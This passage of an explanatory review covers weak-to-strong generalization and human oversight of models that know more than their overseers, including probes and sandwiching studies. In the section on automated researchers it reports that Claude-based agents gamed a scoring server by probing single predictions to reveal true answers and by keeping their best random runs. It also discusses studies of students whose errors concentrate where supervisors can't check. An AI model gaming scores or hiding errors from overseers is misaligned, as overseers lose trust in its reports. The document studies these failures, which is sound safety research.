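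The models came from the GPT-4 family and had no post-training. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. The models worked on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. In chess, the models looked for the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modeling, they predicted which of several chatbot answers people had preferred, as the reward model does in RLHF.

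| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close | Intermediate supervisors |
| Reward modeling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on unlabeled conversations |

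The strong students nearly always outperformed their weak supervisors, but by the smallest margin in reward modeling, the task closest to how RLHF uses overseers' judgments.

The confidence loss trains the student toward a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and the student classifies it as false. If the two count equally, the target becomes 35%, so the student can keep its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. In a field where the student is often confidently wrong, it could entrench those errors.

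In chess, Burns and colleagues also tried passing the supervision through models of intermediate size. The smallest model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labeled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This helped the largest students most. It gave only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modeling.

### Copying mistakes or using existing knowledge

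A student trained on flawed labels might learn only to predict the labels its supervisor would give. It would then be a version of Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, the reporter that outputs what a person would believe. With unlimited data, plain training should produce this imitation and a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues found signs of such copying. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 in reward modeling and about 0.15 on the language tasks. However, finding that moment requires correct answers, which overseers in an obscure field may not have. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

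The other explanation they studied is salience, or how clearly the student already represents the task. To make the reward modeling task more salient, they trained the student to continue the conversations in the data, without including data on which answers people had preferred. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Harris and colleagues think the result supports their view that models can correct errors in feedback when pretraining has made the right rule simpler to learn than the supervisor's mistaken one.

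On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read answers from the large model's internal activity. Classifiers trained on correct labels were right 72% of the time, while training the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy. The classifiers' accuracy rose to 78% when the researchers first trained the model on weak labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to find inside the model, though training the classifiers still required correct labels.

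These explanations lead to different predictions about obscure fields. If copying is the main danger, the kind of mistakes overseers make matters a lot, because a model can learn a shared misconception more easily than scattered mistakes. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Amateurs who guess slightly better than chance might then be safer teachers than amateurs who are all confidently wrong in the same way.

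If salience matters most, the number of documents on a subject should determine how well weak labels work. The imaginary Field B has many documents but few experts, so a model has trained on a lot of material about it, and weak labels may be enough to draw out that knowledge. In Field C, where documents are also scarce, the model has less knowledge to draw out.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much pretraining a student model needs to outperform its weaker supervisor. They trained 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, each from a different point in pretraining, on labels from models with about a billion parameters. The task was to predict which answers people found more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later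 versions succeeded, but their performance eventually leveled off. Students also did better when a simple classifier could already identify the right answers from the pretrained model's internal activity.

This fits the salience explanation, but it is only indirect evidence about obscure fields. A model early in pretraining lacks general ability as well as knowledge, whereas a current model may lack only the documents on one subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it varied the subject matter in a model's training. A small Llama model at first failed to learn from scarce examples or unreliable rewards, but succeeded after training on worked reasoning. More pretraining on text from the relevant domain strengthened the effect, but obscure fields have little such text.

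### The distance between supervisor and student

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) measured how PGR changes as the supervisor gets worse. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and their student was DINO, a much stronger network. They retrained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time to produce supervisors of different quality. PGR was high when the supervisor's accuracy was close to the student's ceiling of 74%, and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse.

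A wide gap between supervisor and student doesn't always mean a low PGR. On the language tasks in the original experiment, PGR rose with a larger student and fell with a smaller supervisor, although both changes widen the gap. In an obscure field, the gap is usually wide because the supervisor knows little, which is the less promising reason. In chess, even a larger student lowered the PGR.

Liu and Alahi address this with several specialized supervisors. The student first learns from a generalist. For each example, the method then picks the specialist whose label is closest to the student's current answer, and it discards labels as likely unreliable when the student and supervisor disagree. This beat a single supervisor by over 15%. Like Yin and colleagues' method, it helps little where the expertise is missing.

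Theory also suggests that a poor supervisor limits its student. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ *C*√*D*

where *D* measures how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's and *C* is a constant. Training on weak labels works by reducing *D*. A student can only be much better than its supervisor if it disagrees with the supervisor a good deal, yet the training discourages disagreement. The inequality doesn't say which of them is right when they disagree, so the student could also be much worse.

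They prove a similar limit for calibration. For yes-or-no questions, the calibration errors of student and supervisor can differ by at most √(1 − e^(−*D*)). If *D* is 0.01, the limit is about 10 percentage points, so a student that closely copies a badly overconfident supervisor will be overconfident too. In tests with small models, better supervisors produced more accurate students, but calibration improved only up to a point and then got worse.

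Other theoretical results are more encouraging, but they rely on assumptions that may not hold in obscure fields. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) reviews and extends a known guarantee that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by roughly the amount they disagree. The usual proof assumes that the student can represent the correct rule, which is plausible for a well-documented subject but much less so for facts the student never read.

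*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in some simplified networks the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. Cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to about a hundredth. Under other conditions, the student improves less or not at all. In a similar simplified setting, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that more weak labels help under some conditions but too many do harm under others. A developer with unlimited amateur labels might therefore do better to use only some of them.

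### Choosing when to use weak labels

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use weak labels only where the student seems not to know the answer. They train a classifier to estimate the probability that the student will get a question right. If that probability is above 80%, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. One of their example questions is whether "acid snow" forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain. The classifier gave the student only a 13% chance of judging this correctly, so the supervisor would label it.

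They tested the method with a 14-billion-parameter student and two supervisors, GPT-2 and the stronger Qwen-1.8B.

| Questions | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | PGR, plain training | PGR, selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | GPT-2 | 65% | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Science | Qwen-1.8B | 84% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Reading | GPT-2 | 65% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Reading | Qwen-1.8B | 79% | 0.18 | 0.41 |
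| Common sense | GPT-2 | 67% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Common sense | Qwen-1.8B | 79% | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective training helped in all six cases, though most of the gap remained in four. The table also shows that PGR can fail to reflect the benefit of a better supervisor. On the science questions, plain training gave about the same PGR with either supervisor, but the student's accuracy was 78% with GPT-2 and 88% with Qwen-1.8B.

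The classifier must itself be trained on correct answers, which Lang and colleagues took from a separate set of science questions. They measured how often it scored a question the student could answer above one it couldn't, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It did so 89% of the time on the science questions in the table, 79% on reading and 48% on mathematical word problems. Even a classifier trained on the mathematical problems reached only 69%. In an obscure field, developers may have to borrow a classifier from another subject and would have no easy way to tell if it had stopped working.

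*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that instead assesses the supervisor, using its internal activity to predict whether each label is right. This is possible when the supervisor is a small model, but nobody can measure a human overseer's reliability this way.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that discarding questions with wrong labels can leave the student worse at hard questions, because the quality of the remaining questions suffers. In an obscure field, the discarded questions would probably be the ones that need specialist knowledge. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes asking a weak supervisor for criticism instead of labels. A nonspecialist who can't answer a question may still notice that an answer contradicts itself, and the comment can be useful as long as it isn't misleading.

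### Unfamiliar cases and shared mistakes

Most of these experiments give the supervisor questions much like those it trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, instead had supervisors trained on ordinary photographs label corrupted ones. They compare this to a radiologist who mislabels rare diseases from outside their usual practice. With 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. Training on an overseer's labels for unfamiliar material can therefore be worse than relying on that overseer directly. But the comparison with rare diseases is imperfect, because the supervisor had already trained on the kinds of objects in the photographs and only the picture quality was new.

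Jeon and colleagues got better results by combining several supervisors. The student starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the best one, without being told which that was.

A supervisor can also make mistakes because it has seen too few unusual cases. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels. A supervisor that has nearly always seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may rely on the background and mislabel a cow in a desert. In their mathematical model, the student always beats the supervisor given enough labels if unusual cases are equally common in the supervisor's training data and the data it labels. If they are more common in one than the other, the student can fail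 to beat the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows.

A doctor who learned from ordinary patients and now labels records for a rare-disease clinic would be a weak supervisor working on unfamiliar cases. Collecting more labels from the same doctor might not help. However, Liu and colleagues improved results on several image datasets by retraining the strong model on the examples where it was most confident.

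If every supervisor makes the same mistake, comparing their labels won't reveal it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a class of simple learners. If the true answer increases by some amount and every supervisor's error decreases by the same amount, the supervisors' labels don't change, so no quantity of unlabeled data can distinguish the two situations. In one of their examples, training on a supervisor's labels helps in one situation and does harm in the other, and any method that lacks true answers will misjudge at least one of the situations at least half the time.

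Li and Cai also show that a supervisor's average error is a poor predictor of what a student will learn from it. In another example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student can filter out mistakes it cannot represent, but it learns the rest.

One proposed solution is to collect some true answers. The number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how much about them remains uncertain, not on the size of the student model. In a field with a few amateur labelers and one busy specialist, the specialist could therefore check a small sample instead of labeling everything. A field with no specialist would still have no way to detect mistakes the labelers share.

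### Methods devised by AI agents

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had found much better training methods than people had. They gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to judge which chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

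One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example. It combines this estimate with the large model's own prediction to correct the labels, giving the prediction more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and uses the student's answers to correct them again.

Unlike the overseers of an obscure field, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the true answers and returned a PGR score. Some agents exploited this by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained from many random starting points and kept the highest-scoring result.

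Developers could still find a method in a well-understood field and use it in an obscure one if it transferred reliably. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on programming. Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and its accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. They suspect their way of asking the model for its opinion was too simple.

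Methods that AI agents find can carry over to larger models in other kinds of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce problems such as deception and excessive agreement with users. Their best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already had tests for those problems, though, so the agents could tell whether they were making progress.

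### How well small models stand in for people

A small model is an imperfect substitute for a human overseer, partly because its gaps in knowledge follow a different pattern. The small models in the original experiment had the same pretraining data as the large ones, so they probably knew a little about most of the same subjects. A person can be an expert in one subject and only able to guess in another. The supervisors in these experiments were mostly mediocre rather than ignorant. Yao and colleagues also assume, in their theory of pretraining's effects, that the supervisor's labels are better than guesses.

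Large models may also copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. They are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including our misconceptions, but on comparatively little text from the small models that supervised them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic.

They also worry that the student may have read human answers to similar questions in pretraining. A future model's most advanced knowledge might be something no person has written down, and that could be harder to draw out. This objection is weaker when the subject is obscure but well documented. In Field B, the answers are in papers that the model has read and its overseers have not, so the experiment resembles that field fairly closely. In Field C, the student may never have seen the answers.

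PGR also doesn't measure how many errors remain. Suppose the overseers' training labels in Fields B and C are right 40% of the time, and training on true answers would bring the model to 90% accuracy in B and 50% in C. With a PGR of 0.5, the student in B would be right 65% of the time, while the student in C would be right only 50% of the time even with a perfect PGR of 1. If the overseers then reviewed the students' answers and missed 80% of the errors, 28% of all answers in B and 40% in C would be uncaught errors. Weak-to-strong training can reduce the number of errors, but it doesn't make the overseer better at catching the rest.

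None of these experiments varies the rarity of the subject, which would be the most direct test. Researchers could count the documents relevant to each question, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and compare PGR for common and rare facts. The supervisor would need to be equally accurate on both groups, since a low PGR on rare facts might otherwise only reflect worse labels. Researchers would also need to report which questions the student still got wrong, because the average could be good even if the errors were concentrated where the supervisor was ignorant.

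## Where weakly supervised models go wrong, and what their internals reveal

A student model can beat its supervisor on average and still fail mostly on questions the supervisor could not have answered, where an overseer is least likely to catch the failures. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They had small models label data for larger ones, as in the other weak-to-strong experiments, but added a second training goal that conflicted with the first.

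### Four kinds of question

For the first goal, harmlessness, the model had to pick the less harmful of two replies to a user's request. The supervisor trained on 4,000 examples with correct labels, then labeled another 4,000 for the student. The researchers kept 4,000 more for testing.

A model counted as knowing the answer to a test question if it gave the right reply a probability of at least 75%. For the student, this probability came from a separate copy trained on correct labels. Each question then fell into one of four groups, depending on which of the two models knew the answer.

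A student model with two conflicting goals has to give up some accuracy on the first goal. The table shows the order in which Yang and colleagues would want it to give up correct answers.

| | Supervisor knows | Supervisor does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Student knows | Third | Last |
| Student does not know | Second | First |

Answers that only the student knows should be the last to be lost, because they are the main benefit of using a stronger model and the supervisor can't notice when they are lost.

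The researchers created the conflict in two ways. In the explicit version, the student received an extra reward during training whenever it favored the harmful reply. In the implicit version, the student also trained on 4,000 examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

The researchers trained each student with and without the conflict, then looked at the test questions it got right only when trained without the conflict. The deception score is the share of these questions whose answers the student knows and the supervisor does not. If there are 100 such questions, and 30 of them have answers that only the student knows, the score is 0.3.

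### Lost answers that the supervisor would miss

In the first experiments, which used reward models, all the deception scores were around or above 0.2, and some were above 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. The score rose with a stronger student and fell with a stronger supervisor. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to produce the preferred replies, and when they changed the threshold from 75% to 70%, 80% or 85%.

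A score of 0.5 means half of the lost answers are ones the supervisor would probably miss. It doesn't give the rate of uncaught errors, because the student might lose only a few answers to the conflict in total.

Yang and colleagues tried to lower the score by giving the student only labels that were correct and that the supervisor was confident about, but this made little difference. Scores were consistently lower, though still well above zero, when the supervisor trained a model of intermediate size, which then trained the final student. The researchers suggest that the intermediate model can correctly answer some questions that the first supervisor can't.

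### Whether this is deception

The word "deception" suggests that the student works out what its supervisor doesn't know and takes advantage of it. Yang and colleagues think something like this may be happening. In the reward model experiments, the student trained on the supervisor's probabilities, which showed where the supervisor was unsure. But the pattern also appeared when the student received only the supervisor's choices.

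A less dramatic explanation is that the supervisor gives worse labels on questions it doesn't understand, so the student learns those answers less well. Yang and colleagues partly concede this. They also trained students without any conflicting goal, some on weak labels and others on correct ones, and again found many losses where only the student knew the answer. They say they can't tell how much of this came from wrong labels.

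They regard the experiments with a conflict as better evidence, because both versions of the student train on the same weak labels. However, the comparison records only whether the student without the conflict got an answer right, and it might have barely done so. In the one case they describe in detail, a user asks how to steal electricity. These are the probabilities that each model gave the harmless reply:

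| Model | Probability of the right reply |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 99% |
| Student trained on weak labels, no conflict | 53% |
| Student trained on weak labels, with conflict | 30% |

The case counts as one the student knows because of the 99%, but that figure comes from a better-trained copy. The student that learned from weak labels was close to guessing, so any small influence could have changed its answer. If many of the lost answers were like this, the deception score would be high without any deception. The failure of the high-confidence labels doesn't rule this out, because removing the labels the supervisor was unsure of also removes most of the training on questions the supervisor doesn't understand. The student's answers to those questions could remain just as easy to change.

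The increase in the score with stronger students has a similar problem. A stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, so more of its losses would fall in that group by chance. Yang and colleagues checked this with their largest GPT-2 model as the supervisor. The score grew faster than the group did, particularly in the explicit version, and they conclude that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive. The comparison suggests that the group's size doesn't fully explain the increase. But it covers only one supervisor, each result comes from a single training run, and weak labels might also hold back a stronger student more.

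Most of the models are also old. The supervisors were mainly versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and the largest student was Llama 3 70B, from 2024. The study is reasonable evidence that a student's losses can concentrate where its supervisor lacks knowledge, but weak evidence that the student does this on purpose.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for a related pattern in Llama models without adding a conflicting goal. They measured the share of a student's errors that fall in the supervisor's "blind spots", where the student gives the right reply a probability below 25% and the supervisor gives it between 25% and 75%.

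They trained supervisors and students on two datasets of human preferences about harmful content, using either fine-tuning, in which a model imitates preferred replies, or reinforcement learning.

| Supervisor's training | Student's training | Blind-spot share, PKU-SafeRLHF | Blind-spot share, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
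| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

With the same supervisor and dataset, the share was always higher when the student was trained with reinforcement learning. But the range is too wide for a single figure to represent how common the problem is, and Osooli and colleagues call their results exploratory.

One proposed early warning sign is how widely the student's confidence varies from case to case. This variation had a correlation of 0.93 with the blind-spot share across the eight settings, and 0.89 without the most extreme setting. Some of this correlation is probably automatic, since a student needs extreme confidence scores to be confidently wrong.

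Unlike the deception score, the blind-spot share counts cases where the student is sure of a wrong answer even if it never had the right one, so it would include honest mistakes. It leaves out cases where the supervisor is also confidently wrong, although an overseer would miss those errors too.

Neither study examines the student's internals to see whether it still represents the correct answer it failed to give. If it does, an overseer might be able to recover the answer without knowing the subject.

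### Reading the answer from inside the model

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob's error was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. They trained eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions, which gave them 96 quirky models.

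The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. They trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions in each set, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model's own answers followed Bob's errors. The easy questions represent those an overseer can check, and the hard ones represent those an overseer can't check, where the model may be wrong or misleading.

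They measured how often a probe rated a true statement above a false one, which would happen half the time by chance. The best kind of probe did so 79% of the time, compared with 53% for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 87% for one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the difference between the other two, calculated in the same way as PGR. When the researchers did not restrict training to easy questions, it recovered 89%.

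So the models usually still represented the truth while giving Bob's answer. The truth was easiest to recover from their middle layers. In later layers, some probes instead tracked the answer the model was about to give.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model was being untruthful, without recovering the right answer. They recorded the usual pattern of probe results on Alice's easy questions and measured how far other cases departed from it. In 95% of comparisons, the best version rated one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's. In an obscure field, an overseer could use a warning like this to decide which answers to send to a specialist.

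A real model's prompt wouldn't contain a name that marks when the model is truthful. Mallen and colleagues also point out that a model's answers might match the truth wherever people can check, without the model ever tracking the truth. One example is the human simulator, the reporter that outputs what a person would believe. The experiment shows that probes can recover knowledge that a model has and doesn't use in its answer, but not that they would work on a human simulator.

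### Small cities and little-read books

Four of the 12 question sets come close to testing obscurity. Three are about cities, and the researchers counted questions about smaller cities as harder. The fourth asks who wrote a book, and they counted questions about books with fewer ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers, as harder. They chose these measures because earlier work had found that models know less about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few visits.

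Only one of the four question sets gives a usable result. Its questions were about whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob's error was to say yes if the city was east of Greenwich. The best method recovered 92% of the difference on the smallest cities. In the sets about regional capitals and about authors, the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so there was almost no difference to recover and the percentages are meaningless. The researchers left out the last set, on whether a city had more than 30,000 people, because the answer was yes for every city in the easiest quarter.

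Even the 92% result is weak evidence of obscure knowledge. Someone who has never heard of a small town can infer its hemisphere from its country, and so can a model. City size also didn't predict how well the models answered. A harder test would ask for facts that can't be inferred this way.

### Where the correct labels come from

A probe trained on correct answers still needs someone to supply them. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how many correct answers a probe needs. For one test, they took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made a false version of each. For example, they paired the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army with the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps.

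They trained probes on up to a million such statements. The best probe rated a false statement above a true one 18% of the time on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 5.6% of the time on the largest, which has 72 billion. Probes on larger models also needed far fewer labels. To get halfway from guessing to its best performance, a probe needed about 8,200 labels on the smallest model and about 240 on the largest.

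One specialist could label 240 statements, so probes might be practical in a field with very few experts. But getting halfway still means rating the statements in the wrong order about 28% of the time. Wu and Wei's figures are also averages over 37 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and political parties, so we can't tell from them how many labels a probe would need in an obscure field.

Without a specialist, an overseer would have to train the probe on one subject and use it on another. The evidence that this works is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally fail on new kinds of task. Probes trained on different tasks mostly relied on unrelated patterns of internal activity, and a probe transferred well only when the patterns were similar. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test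 of many academic subjects, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU questions. A probe could therefore work well in one obscure field and be useless in another, and a developer would need some correct answers from each field to find out.

### Telling the model who is judging

In evaluation-conditioned training, developers tell a model how reliable each evaluator is, to try to draw out the model's knowledge without examining its internals. In the arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues, a model had to say whether a user's one-digit sum was right. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and a reward of *s* for accepting one, where *s* was the evaluator's suggestibility, or how easily the evaluator was fooled. Each prompt stated this suggestibility, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The researchers then tested the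 model with a suggestibility of 0%, which it had never seen.

The original Qwen model was right only 52.6% of the time, mostly because it accepted many wrong sums. Accuracy was 51.5% after ordinary training and 73.8% after evaluation-conditioned training. A control model whose prompts gave the wrong suggestibility scores was right 48.4% of the time, so the benefit came from accurate information about the evaluator, not from the extra text.

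Some of the training feedback was good, though. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong sum received a higher reward than accepting it, so the training included cases where honesty received the highest reward, along with a label that identified them. Doing the same in an obscure field would require at least a few evaluators who can recognize errors, and a developer who knows which evaluators those are.

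A second experiment had no unbiased evaluators. Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model on political articles written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each article labeled by its point of view. They then asked the model for unbiased writing on new topics. An AI grader judged 64.8% of its paired responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before training on any of the articles, so the method avoided a little under half of the drop seen without labels.

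The political slants also pointed in opposite directions, so the model could infer that the unbiased position lay between them. Nonspecialists who share a misconception all err in the same direction, so their errors give a model less evidence about the correct answer. Neither experiment involved an obscure subject, and a model that can write a news article presumably knows one-digit addition.

### Doing without labels

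Some researchers try to avoid unreliable labels by having the model produce its own. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together well according to the model, using the score

score = *α* × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

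where *α* sets the balance between the two. Mutual predictability is high if the model could guess each label from all the others. The second term prevents easy solutions such as calling everything true, because two different answers to the same mathematical problem can't both be right.

The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape a poor starting point. The developers then train the model on the finished labels.

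On tests of school mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct labels. On judgments of which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on labels from paid workers. Wen and colleagues also used it to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, which did about as well overall as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels. Their assistant was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and programming.

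Another of their experiments resembles oversight by someone who knows too little. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, people could tell which was the man's about 60% of the time. The model was right 80% of the time with its own labels, the same as with correct ones. Prompting it with people's labels, only 53.8% of which were right, did not bring out this ability.

The method can find only distinctions that are already salient to the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance, since nothing in the poems indicated that rule. In an obscure field, a worse possibility is that the model finds a different rule that is just as coherent, such as a popular misconception.

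Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for problems like this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used several methods that need no labels and some that learn from an easier task, but not internal coherence maximization. In one test, they added a note to math problems saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, they asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

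In the imaginary Field B, where the model is right 90% of the time, most of the examples available for training would be correct answers. Canavan and colleagues studied a similar imbalance in another test, which asked models to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them rated a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. With the larger of two Llama models, a probe trained to tell which of two numbers is bigger rated the safe sequence higher 87% of the time. The imbalance didn't affect this probe because it wasn't trained on the commands.

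Field C has many questions that the model can't answer. To test a comparable case, the researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but every method was about equally confident about both. Combining several methods helped in some tests but not reliably in others. Value judgments are only a rough substitute for rare facts, which do have a right answer. But if the result carries over, an overseer who relied on these methods in Field C would get confident labels for questions the model knows nothing about, and would have no correct answers to check them against.

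## Experiments in which people check models that know more than they do

To measure which of a model's errors people catch, researchers need participants who know less than the model and an independent way to tell which of its answers are right. A design called sandwiching provides both. A nonspecialist works on a task with a model that knows more about the subject, and a specialist scores the result. The design gets its name because the model's ability falls between those of the two people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, explain that the nonspecialist should complete the task reliably and have good reason to believe the result is correct.

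The specialist takes no part until the end, so a method that works in such an experiment might also work in a field with no specialists. But researchers can run the experiment only where a specialist or an answer key exists, so they always have to extrapolate to the most obscure fields.

In an encouraging early experiment, reported in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people discuss difficult questions with a language model. Some questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and others were about long passages. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants described cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, which Bowman and colleagues thought had helped.

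Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and offer a less encouraging explanation. They suspect that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If cross-examination had exposed the model's errors, longer conversations should have gone better. But on the MMLU questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern could also arise because people talk longer about harder questions.

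An invented example shows how that simple strategy can work. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a participant knows 30 of the answers, including 10 that the model gets wrong. By using their own answers to those 30 questions and the model's answers to the rest, the participant gets 80 right without noticing a flaw in the model's output. In an obscure field, a nonspecialist would know few or none of the answers that the model gets wrong, so this gain would mostly or entirely disappear.

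### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. In the first experiment, 192 people answered one two-choice question on each subject. They answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers told participants the model was right most of the time but not always. They had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

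Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have done better by copying its direct answers, which were right 75% of the time.

Participants caught some of the model's errors. Each person had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. The 120 uncaught errors were about 16% of all answers, compared with 25% if everyone had accepted every model answer. But the overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants also failed to accept about 18% of the model's correct answers, which more than canceled the benefit of catching errors.

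The count of 72 successes also overstates what the participants did. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants led the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by asking about it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that this wouldn't work on a model that gives consistent wrong answers, or on one that deceives competently.

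Half of the participants had first read arguments from the model for both answers. They were 73% accurate overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant in the planned test. However, they did better on the questions where the model's direct answer was wrong.

The second experiment gave people web access and much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same subjects. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of things to look up when checking its answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in one word, and the list included both words.

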